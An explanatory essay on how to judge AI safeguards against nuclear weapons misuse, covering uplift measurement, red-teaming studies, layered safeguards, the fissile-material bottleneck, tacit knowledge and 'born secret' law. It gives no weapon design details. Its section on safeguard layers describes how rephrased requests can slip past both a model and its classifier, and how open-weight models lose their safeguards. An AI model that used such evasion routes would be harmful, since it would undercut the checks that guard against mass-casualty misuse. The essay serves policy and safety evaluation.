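# Judging AI safeguards against nuclear weapons misuse

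## What is nuclear uplift from an AI model, and what counts as a safeguard?

AI safeguards against nuclear weapons misuse are the measures AI companies use to try to keep people from using AI to obtain or build a nuclear weapon. These measures mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, and the models can then answer questions, write computer code and work through technical problems in most sciences, including nuclear physics. Nearly all the people who ask them about nuclear matters, such as students, reactor engineers, doctors and historians, have innocent reasons. But power stations and bombs rely on the same physics, so developers have to serve all these people while withholding help from the very few who want a weapon.

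Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks, policies that tie the release of a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Anthropic has also built a detector for conversations about nuclear weapons, together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering their spread. Whether such measures do any good depends first on how much a model could help someone seeking a nuclear weapon.

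### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success that a model adds over what the actor could do without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with books, the web and other available models)

P stands for probability, and success here means a working nuclear weapon. Everything after the minus sign is the baseline.

In an invented example, a small group needs only an understanding of how a weapon works and a supply of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. With a library and a search engine, the group has a 60% chance of understanding the physics well enough. A model raises that to 90%. The group has no chance of getting the material, so its chance of success is 0.6 × 0 without the model and 0.9 × 0 with it. The uplift is the difference between the two, which is zero even though the model's answers were fluent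 and correct and the group learned something from them.

If the group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the material, the same answers raise its chance of success by 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003. For a government with an even chance of getting the material, they raise it by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. A real programme has many more than two steps, and the steps are not independent, but help with one step still matters only as far as the actor can manage the rest.

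A transcript in which a model explains something alarming proves little by itself. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make this criticism of red teaming, the practice of asking people or systems to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red teaming usually stops once harmful text appears, and nobody measures what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. The ratio works well for many tasks but can mislead for nuclear weapons, because most actors start with almost no chance of success. A rise from one chance in a million to five in a million is a ratio of 5 and a difference of four in a million. (If the baseline is zero and the model adds anything, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag.) The difference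 is useful because one can multiply it by the number of people likely to try and by the harm a success would do. Even a very small difference may be worth preventing when that harm is a destroyed city.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of expert-sounding answers without measured uplift. The study tested a pre-release model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. Its 527 non-specialist participants wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it on one day and revised with it on the next. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. In the nuclear domain, they rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 26%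 of cases, well above the researchers' 10% threshold. Yet the plans written with the model were not materially better than the others. The model produced what the researchers counted as material uplift only in the radiological domain.

This evidence is useful but narrower than it sounds. Amazon's own staff led the test of what appears to be Amazon's own model, with outside specialists as co-authors. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with a budget of $75,000 acquiring nuclear material and carrying it across a border. It did not involve planning how to build a weapon. A finding of "no material uplift" is also weaker than a finding of no uplift. An improvement on a measure counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with its help. A clear gain in only one of these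 sets of plans would still have counted as no material uplift. The researchers also applied the Bonferroni correction, a strict statistical adjustment for multiple comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues single out as capable of hiding real risks. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a claim of safety requires showing that any effect is below a limit set in advance.

The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as the choice of test. One developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Gupta and colleagues took that to mean a search engine. But people can try another chatbot if one refuses, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that some companies have begun to measure their models against their competitors'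 rather than against a world without AI. The definition above also uses competitors' models as the baseline, since it asks what this model adds. The drawback is that if five companies release equally helpful models, each can truthfully report that its own adds nothing, even though the five together have added a great deal.

### Whose chance of success?

Uplift depends on both the model and the actor using it, and it is useful to distinguish four kinds of actor. A lone individual has little money, no laboratory and no colleagues. A terrorist group may have funds, recruits and patience, but it must work in hiding. A state with a weak technical base has territory, a budget and lawful reasons to buy some nuclear technology, but lacks trained people. A state with a strong technical base also has trained people, and may be able to build its own AI systems.

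For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons experts about where AI might matter. They use "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for improvements in what skilled actors can do. The formula covers both kinds of help. The experts expected strong states to gain the most, because they can train models for the purpose on proprietary or classified data. They expected weaker states and non-state groups to benefit more modestly, from quicker access to open knowledge. Many thought that anyone who needs AI for the basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers. These are judgements from 2025 about a subject with almost no historical cases, and the models have improved since. If the experts are right, though, strong states have the most to gain from AI but are the least likely to put their questions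 to a company's chatbot, so a developer's safeguards bear mainly on the other three actors.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), groups without state backing probably can't build a modern weapon, but a crude device is possible with information already public, and the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material.

### The stages of a weapons programme

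Each kind of actor may get stuck at a different point. Bajema and Zarka divide the work into five stages:

- Research and development is the scientific work of learning how the materials and the weapon behave and how to make them.
- Acquisition means getting the raw materials, equipment and facilities.
- Production turns a small-scale process into one that yields enough fissile material and enough components.
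- Weaponisation converts the material into a usable weapon, through design, fabrication, assembly and testing.
- Delivery is the means of bringing the weapon to its target.

A programme has to get through all of these stages, although a group that steals fissile material in usable form skips most of production. The scenario in the study by Gupta and colleagues is almost entirely about acquisition, so its result is not evidence for or against a model's ability to help with weaponisation.

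### Neighbouring dangers

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and it destroys by blast and heat as well as radiation. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It does not need fissile material, and getting that material is the obstacle that stops most people who try to make a nuclear weapon. A model may well therefore add more to someone's chances of building a dirty bomb than of building a nuclear weapon. A developer who reports a single result for "radiological and nuclear" risk obscures this difference.

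Nuclear uplift can also mean help with attacking a civilian nuclear site. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which summarizes workshops that this industry body held with nuclear security experts, names two outcomes as the most severe: theft of material that could go into a weapon, and sabotage that releases radiation from a plant. In both cases, the worrying help has little to do with weapons physics. Case Lackner and Kara, who took part in the same project, report that the experts were most worried that a model could gather and combine scattered public information to help an attacker choose a target and plan the attack. A detector that looks for questions about weapon design could miss this, since the conversation might never mention a weapon.

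### The layers of a safeguard

AI developers use "safeguard" to mean a measure intended to prevent or detect misuse of a model. They usually combine several, which are easiest to tell apart by following a model from its development to its use.

Before training, the developer can filter out documents that would teach the model something dangerous, since the model cannot easily repeat what it never learned. However, much of the relevant science has harmless uses, and a model with web access can look up what the developer removed. The Frontier Model Forum regards the effectiveness of filtering as an open research question.

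During training, the developer can teach the model to refuse. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so it may still answer a question asked in an unexpected form. Amazon did this after the study described above, adding training examples aimed at the kinds of radiological help the study had found. It also updated its content moderation. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer crossed their thresholds.

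Once a model is in use, developers can use classifiers to monitor conversations. A classifier is a separate AI system that labels a conversation, in this case as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter. An input classifier checks what the user has written before the model replies, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. The developer must still decide whether to block the answer, record the exchange or send it to a human reviewer. A system that only records exchanges will not stop the first answer from reaching the user.

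Account review works more slowly. Reviewers can look through an account's history for patterns that no single message shows. For example, forty related questions about metallurgy over two months may look suspicious even if each one looks like homework. Reviewers can also clear someone whom the classifier flagged by mistake. They can suspend an account, but only after the user has read the earlier answers.

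The last layer is restricted release, which governs who gets the model. A developer may offer its most capable version only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or hold back particular functions. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up this control, along with any classifiers and account reviews that it runs on its own servers.

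Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the layers miss independently. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are independent, one in a thousand gets through. But the misses may be related, because an innocent-looking phrasing that misleads the model may mislead the classifier for the same reason. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same requests and stop no more than one layer would.

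### The other meaning of "safeguards"

In the nuclear field, "safeguards" has an older meaning. IAEA safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They apply to material and facilities, not to a chatbot's answers. The two senses now appear side by side. When Bajema and Zarka recommend stronger nuclear safeguards, they mean the inspection system. The National Academies' webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* includes AI "informing safeguards approaches" among its subjects, meaning the use of AI to help inspectors. Anthropic's Safeguards team, by contrast, works on misuse of the company's AI models.

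### Three questions for judging a safeguard

Judging a safeguard involves estimating three probabilities for a given actor: the chance of success without the model, with the model but no safeguard, and with both the model and its safeguard.

1. **Is there uplift to prevent?** If the unguarded model adds nothing to the actor's chances, even a perfect safeguard prevents nothing, however many alarming requests it blocks.
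2. **Does the safeguard prevent it?** A safeguard that works fully brings the actor's chance back down to what it was without the model. One that stops the clumsy requests and lets the skilful ones through may leave most of the uplift in place.
3. **Can the actor get the same help elsewhere?** Other models and open sources set the floor below which no single developer's safeguard can push the actor's chance.

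The answer to the last of these questions is already part of the baseline in the definition of uplift, but the question needs asking separately because the answer can change overnight without the developer doing anything. For example, if only one company's model can give a certain kind of help, its safeguard may matter much less once another company releases a model that gives the same help to anyone.

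## How much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon is missing knowledge?

Most specialists would say that missing knowledge is a rather small part of the difficulty, because the main obstacle is getting fissile material, which is very hard to make and closely guarded where it exists. This applies more to terrorists than to governments, because a government can try to make the material itself, which takes a great deal of know-how.

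### Why the material dominates

Less than 1% of natural uranium can be used in a weapon. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes specialised plant, skilled staff and usually years of work. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a programme needs a reactor to produce it and another plant to extract it from the used fuel. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describes getting enough weapon-usable uranium or plutonium as the most significant technological barrier to a weapon.

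The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the fissile material. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

Producing the material is also what exposes a programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium tend to be large or to release detectable traces, while a team can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the material, so the most expensive stage of a secret programme is also the one other governments are looking for.

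Around 2000, Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon design papers from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. When it renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it had produced no weapons-usable uranium, and its officials told inspectors that nobody in the country had been competent to assess the design papers. Iraq, by contrast, had trained scientists, a large budget and a serious design effort before 1991, but war ended its programme before it had made enough material for a single weapon.

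Both programmes lacked material, but Libya also lacked people who knew how to use what it had bought, and the documents did not supply that knowledge.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development. By their definitions, which appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge is whatever "can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. A bread recipe is explicit, but knowing by feel that the dough needs more water is tacit.

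The two Edinburgh researchers drew on the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and on what designers remembered of their work. In a popular version of their study for The Independent, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the only difficulty to be producing the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

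MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapon would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A later team would partly have to reinvent it, even with all the surviving papers. Language models learn mostly from what people have written down, so if the argument is right, a model starts roughly where that team would, with the papers but no experienced designers to learn from.

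Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a site, and institutions that can run a very large construction project. He calls the list incomplete. An AI model might do some of the work of the physicists, chemists and other specialists, but it can't replace a processing plant.

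There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One is that the experts who vouch for its importance may have a stake in the question. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that how much tacit knowledge matters is always open to debate, and that people's positions follow their interests. A weapons designer who says that nobody can learn the craft from paper may well be right, but he is also making a case for keeping weapons laboratories open.

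The state laboratories wanted weapons that were reliable, safe to store and small enough to deliver, but a terrorist group could settle for far less. Case Lackner and Kara consider a crude device possible with public information. The Nth Country Experiment, a US exercise of the 1960s, supported that view, but only for a design on paper.

The most important objection for AI is that the definition doesn't separate knowledge nobody has written down from knowledge nobody could write down. A good model may be able to reconstruct some of the first kind from neighbouring fields, or talk a technician through a fault step by step. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can codify experts' insights and suggest ways to fix problems, but they hold that it cannot replace dexterity, or judgement when something unexpected happens. How much of the tacit knowledge is of each kind is unknown. The 1995 study can't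 settle this because its evidence predates machines that could answer a technician's questions.

### What weapons experts expect

The fullest attempt to gather expert opinion is a study by Bajema and Zarka, which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for. They looked five to ten years ahead. They used a literature review and preliminary interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then discussed the findings at a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries.

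Most respondents agreed that specialised predictive models could help with simulation and numerical work in weapon design if good data existed. They rated generative AI, which includes chatbots, as only a modest aid. They saw some promise in using AI to improve enrichment processes and find faults in them, but expected the complexity of the work and the shortage of data to limit its usefulness. They expected 3D printing and robotics to help slightly with making components, but doubted their value for the most sensitive parts.

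Under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", Bajema and Zarka argue that AI may make a working nuclear weapons programme faster or less wasteful, but doesn't help anyone who was held back by a lack of material. They also think it does not much reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme.

According to the report's main text, technically strong states gain the most, but the appendix suggests that the effect may be greater for countries newly seeking a weapon than for established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs. Both can be true if the country that gains the most has good engineers and no weapon yet. But that is arguably the country whose access would improve, so the distinction between efficiency and accessibility is less clear than the heading suggests.

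This kind of survey, called expert elicitation, is a reasonable way to find out where people who understand the steps expect obstacles and where they disagree, which tells researchers what to test. It doesn't measure uplift, because none of the respondents watched one team try to build something with a model and another team try without one. The published overview also gives its results in words such as "most", without percentages, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from near unanimity.

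The forty experts may also all be making the same mistake. Unlike weather forecasters, who learn from their errors every week, they have had almost no cases to learn from. Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of the nuclear field can make its experts complacent about a fast-moving technology. They also say their assessment could change quickly, for instance if AI becomes able to do hands-on work through robots or to advance science by itself.

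### From bomb design to theft

The Frontier Model Forum took the material barrier as its starting point. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the research institute that also published Bajema and Zarka's study. It reported on the workshops in January 2026. According to Case Lackner and Kara, AI developers and nuclear security experts held their main meetings online in July and October.

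The participants turned from weapon design to theft of material and sabotage of nuclear sites for two reasons. First, the Frontier Model Forum names access to high-quality nuclear material as the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. Second, experts told the workshops that progress on weapon design was difficult without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information, whereas people can discuss the security of a site without either. Because the shift came partly from what the participants could discuss, it is weaker evidence about the danger of design help than it might appear.

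For theft, the relevant knowledge is about a particular site and how it is guarded. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and gaining the skills, and carrying it out. The participants expected models to help mainly before the attack is carried out, since the published documents are too long and technical for most people to use unaided. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still have to get in physically. Some experts also doubted that the newest models added much, since computers could already sift large amounts of data.

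The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. That may be right, but the conclusion suits the Forum, an industry body that also funded the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara, who describe their report as independent, also expect most of the burden to fall on the nuclear security community, because users can disable the safeguards on open-weight models and some developers may not build adequate ones.

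The Vienna Center contributed to all three reports, so they do not count as three independent confirmations of the material barrier. Shaw and colleagues, who worked separately, also ranked that barrier first. None of these sources shows that a government faces the same obstacles as a thief.

### Could models replace the skilled staff?

A government that cannot steal or buy fissile material has to make it, so part of the difficulty of getting the material is knowing how to produce it. Several people interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, could make secret enrichment easier. A small arsenal needs far less enrichment capacity than a civilian power programme, so the plant can be smaller and harder to spot. The interviewees thought AI might spread esoteric and tacit knowledge, or speed up research by identifying dead ends. The report does not establish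 that AI would have these effects. It presents a range of opinions without claiming a consensus, and its questions were mostly about what might lead to nuclear weapons being used.

A nuclear programme has always needed skilled people to design a weapon and to hide the work. Allison and Herzog think language models may soon do some of what those people do, and that in the worst case the best models could rival whole design teams within a few years. This could happen even if nobody trains a model to design weapons. Companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and some of that ability carries over to weapons work.

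A natural objection is that governments often struggle to absorb new technology. Allison and Herzog cite a version of this from the political scientist Montgomery, based on earlier nuclear programmes slowed by complexity and weak institutions. They answer that AI is already in general use, so most countries will have people who know how to work with it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is partly fair, but the hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, while people who are good with a chatbot don't necessarily know how to run an enrichment plant.

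Their second claim is about concealment. If models and new manufacturing methods shrink a programme until it no longer stands out, a government may succeed simply because nobody stops it. That is uplift too, since being caught is one of the commonest ways to fail. To study it, Allison and Herzog built an index of who is ahead, the states that hide or the inspectors and agencies that look for them:

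RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. P(t) is the ability of would-be nuclear states to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect them. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. Allison and Herzog chose these unitless values to reflect a consensus that detection currently has the advantage.

P then follows an S-curve, rising fast and levelling off towards a ceiling of 120:

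P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

In their three scenarios, the growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of about three years ("Limited AI"), 25 months ("Disruptive AI") and seven months ("Transformative AI"). D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

To turn the gap into a risk, they assume that secret weapons programmes are attempted worldwide at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. By their formula, the chance of catching one is about 98% when the hiding side is ten points behind on the index, 55% when the two sides are level and 12% when the hiding side is ten points ahead. The chance never drops below 10%.

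The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. "Better detection" means three large upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6, and a better ability to tell real signals from noise. "More attempts" means states try up to four times as often once hiding looks easy.

| Scenario | Basic case | Better detection | More attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
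| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection can contain the risk if technology advances at a moderate pace, but does much less if AI advances very fast. In that case, they would put more weight on controlling the technology, for example by restricting the release of model weights, and on giving states fewer reasons to want a weapon.

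They call the index a heuristic, a device for organising thought. It can't be more than that, because every figure in the calculation is an assumption or follows from one. The chance of detection changes so sharply when the hiding side takes the lead that the basic case needs only one multiplication. About 90% of attempts escape detection during that lead, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, for each year it lasts. In the slowest scenario, the hiding side takes the lead after 6.3 years and keeps it for the remaining 3.7, which gives about 0.17 undetected attempts and a 16% chance of at least one.

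The percentages depend heavily on the starting values. If P started at 40 instead of 20, still behind detection, the 16% would become about 31%. If it started at 10, the result would be below 1%. Allison and Herzog describe their simulations as robust as long as detection starts ahead, but these changes preserve only the order of the three scenarios, not the percentages.

The other inputs are no better supported. The seven-month doubling time describes the growth of certain AI abilities, and there is no evidence that hiding a nuclear programme gets easier at the same rate. The rate of attempts assumes that each of ten advanced states has a 0.5% chance of making one per year. Allison and Herzog check this rate against secret programmes discovered since 1991, a count that leaves out any that stayed secret. P also combines AI with 3D printing, machine tools and other technology, and the result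 counts undetected attempts whether or not they end in a working weapon. So even a reader who accepts all the inputs cannot use the model to work out the uplift from AI.

The remaining argument is plausible, and the experts' surveys do not refute it. Bajema and Zarka's respondents judged that AI was not yet changing who could build a weapon, while Allison and Herzog ask what would follow if it began to. Both sides rely on judgement, and only one has expressed its judgement in numbers.

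### Where knowledge is the binding limit

A lone individual lacks nearly everything on Dennis's list, the material above all, so knowledge is not the limit.

A terrorist group is in much the same position until it has stolen or bought fissile material. Before then, the most useful knowledge for it is about guarded sites and the people who work there. Afterwards, its ignorance of weapon design and lack of practical skill would matter, and it would have to overcome both in hiding and probably in a hurry. Help with design is therefore of little use to most groups, but could be very useful to the very rare group that has the material.

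A state with a strong technical base is limited mainly by the political decision to build a weapon and the risk of getting caught. Its experts can find out what they don't know. AI models may save them time, although Bajema and Zarka note that AI specialists and nuclear engineers seldom work in the same teams, which could slow even a rich programme.

Missing knowledge most clearly limits a state with a weak technical base. Such a state may buy the equipment and still fail, as Libya did, because it lacks people who can make it work. It would most need help running plants, finding faults and managing a large project, and weapon design would matter later. Many of its questions would look like an engineer's in a civilian factory.

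## Does a model need secret data to give real help?

A model probably doesn't need secret data to give real help with a rough weapon design on paper. Physicists with no access to secrets have come close to producing one and may have succeeded. Secret data matter more to someone who needs to be confident that the weapon will work.

The question matters for AI safeguards because companies train their public models mostly on public text. If only secret information is dangerous, those models contain nothing dangerous.

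### The training-data argument

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She has called Anthropic's promise that its model Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". Her argument has three steps:

1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets.
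3. So Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal, and a classifier meant to stop it from revealing them is pointless.

(Her criticism of the classifier's red-team tests is a separate argument.)

Khlaaf makes the second step conditional on Claude never having had access to secrets. That condition is probably met, but outsiders can't check it, because AI companies don't publish their full training data and secret information sometimes slips into public documents.

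The first step is open to doubt, because a model that cannot recite a document it has never seen may still reach a conclusion that no document states. Suppose one medical paper reports that a certain oil thins the blood, and another that a certain disease involves thick blood. Someone who reads both can guess at a treatment that neither paper mentions. Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, is among those who make this reply to Khlaaf. Future models may also reason further than present ones. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* argues similarly that models can read across thousands of documents and fill in missing data.

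Even if both steps are right, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that only secrets would give real help. That is doubtful for a state with a weak technical base, which would mostly need help with ordinary engineering.

The assumption can be partly tested for weapon design, because people tried to design a bomb from public sources long before chatbots existed.

### The Nth Country Experiment

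In the early 1960s, American officials spoke of the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of other countries might get the bomb. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began studying whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secret information.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes US government records, the laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for other work in 1966. The physicists' task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, one that would give a small nation real influence in foreign affairs.

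The participants could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and technical support. The laboratory denied them all classified information and kept them apart from its weapons designers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a designer's raised eyebrow might have revealed whether they were on the right track. They had security clearances only because anything they worked out about weapon design would be secret by law.

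The physicists chose the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945 because they thought it had more potential and found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers later remarked that a government might care more about quick results than an interesting problem. The physicists had the design ready by December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967.

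Whether the device would have worked is disputed. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, cites press interviews in which the participants said they had succeeded. Dobson remembered a senior designer, James Frank, telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks this is thin evidence (*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, 2012). He points to the few uncensored sentences of the Livermore reviewers' critique. The reviewers found that the laboratory's calculations, made with computer codes the physicists did not have, disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and they considered the physicists' confidence in the yield unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.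 The Nuclear Museum also considers the outcome undetermined.

The Archive's 2025 release weakens his objection a little. It describes how Frank, introducing the classified briefings that followed the experiment, listed its success among the facts that were not secret. It also includes a State Department notice from the time that calls the design "workable". Both are better evidence than a remark recalled decades later, but neither gives a yield, and the notice's author had only heard a briefing.

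The Department of Energy still withholds the report's conclusions, most of the design, and the whole list of publications the physicists read, even though every publication on the list was public. The department is presumably protecting the selection, which would save a reader much of the searching. If so, a model could give real help by picking out the right publications, without any secret data.

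### What the experiment left out

The three physicists only had to produce a design. They assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories, workshops and explosives plants it needed. According to the experiment's report, the main expense would be producing the plutonium. A typical estimate was that the production facilities would cost $60 million in 1960s money and need several hundred staff.

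When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists would have managed it, Frank suggested not. He placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and the laboratory had picked them from candidates who could do independent research. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that this was the big secret, and the first explosion had already revealed it.

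Even on the favourable reading, the experiment shows only that three very able physicists, with a good library, a large computer and three years, could do without secrets. This counts against the assumption that only secrets help. But anyone who can hire such people already has a high baseline for the design stage, and a model would mostly save them time. A model could add more for a group without such physicists, but it would have to supply their judgement as well as the knowledge they gained from reading.

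Secret data are still useful for predicting how a weapon will behave. Wellerstein argues that gaining confidence in such predictions has been the hardest part of design since 1945. American and Soviet designers gained it through a long series of nuclear tests, using the measurements to correct their equations. A model can't get those measurements from physics textbooks. This limit matters more to a government that wants a dependable arsenal than to a terrorist group, which could settle for a far smaller explosion.

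### A student's design

Before the Livermore experiment, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania, none of them an expert in the subject, had worked through the open literature on the bomb in a series of seminars. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they used pre-war papers on fission and the Smyth report, the US government's technical history of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945. The government had cut the report for security, and it barely mentioned plutonium chemistry. The cuts therefore covered part of making fissile material, which is most of the difficulty in building a bomb.

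In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, made the best-known amateur attempt to design an atomic bomb, in a paper supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson had agreed to supervise him on the condition that Dyson would supply no classified information. Phillips used textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. He later wrote that the design impressed him less than how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information, which "gave me the shivers".

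For Fast Company, Phillips is a forerunner of the language model, which can do the same collecting faster and on a larger scale. The parallel is good as far as collecting goes. But some of what Phillips learned came from asking people, so it was not sitting in a text that a developer could have fed to a model. (A model that can send emails could ask too.)

Zhang and Henderson go beyond the evidence when they write, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, that Phillips demonstrated how easy it is to design a nuclear weapon on paper. People on campus argued for months over whether his bomb would work, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. Wellerstein notes that critics said nobody could be confident of the result, which is also his own complaint about the Livermore design. Phillips concluded that if a mediocre student could design a bomb, the government had to guard plutonium better.

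### Secret from birth

The US government classified Phillips's paper, even though he used no secret documents to write it. An unusual feature of American law allowed this.

Nuclear information is secret by default in the United States, whereas most other government information is open until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, or on its use to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government only has to show that the information fits the definition and that the person publishing it has the state of mind the Act requires. It does not have to show that an official classified the information or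 that anybody leaked it.

Goodale was writing about the case in which the doctrine came before a court. In February 1979, The Progressive, a small political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article from public sources and interviews. The department replied that much of it was Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

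The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government answered that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, told the court in writing that he had not seen the article's main ideas in the public literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted the government an injunction, although he knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way. He accepted that some of the information was public, but he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in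 Life magazine.

This is close to Stephenson's point about models, and it comes from a case in which a writer with no secret documents alarmed the Department of Energy. But it isn't proof, because Warren acknowledged that the experts whose written statements he relied on flatly disagreed.

Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by avoiding blind alleys. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had made a basic mistake about chain reactions that nobody in the field noticed for about a year. Bajema and Zarka's experts expect roughly the same kind of uplift from AI, which is time saved for a government that already has the means.

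No higher court ruled on the doctrine. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up the case, and the article appeared in November 1979.

### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

A chatbot's answer, like a student's paper, might be secret from birth. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, think it quite possible that a model giving instructions for a bomb is communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public text.

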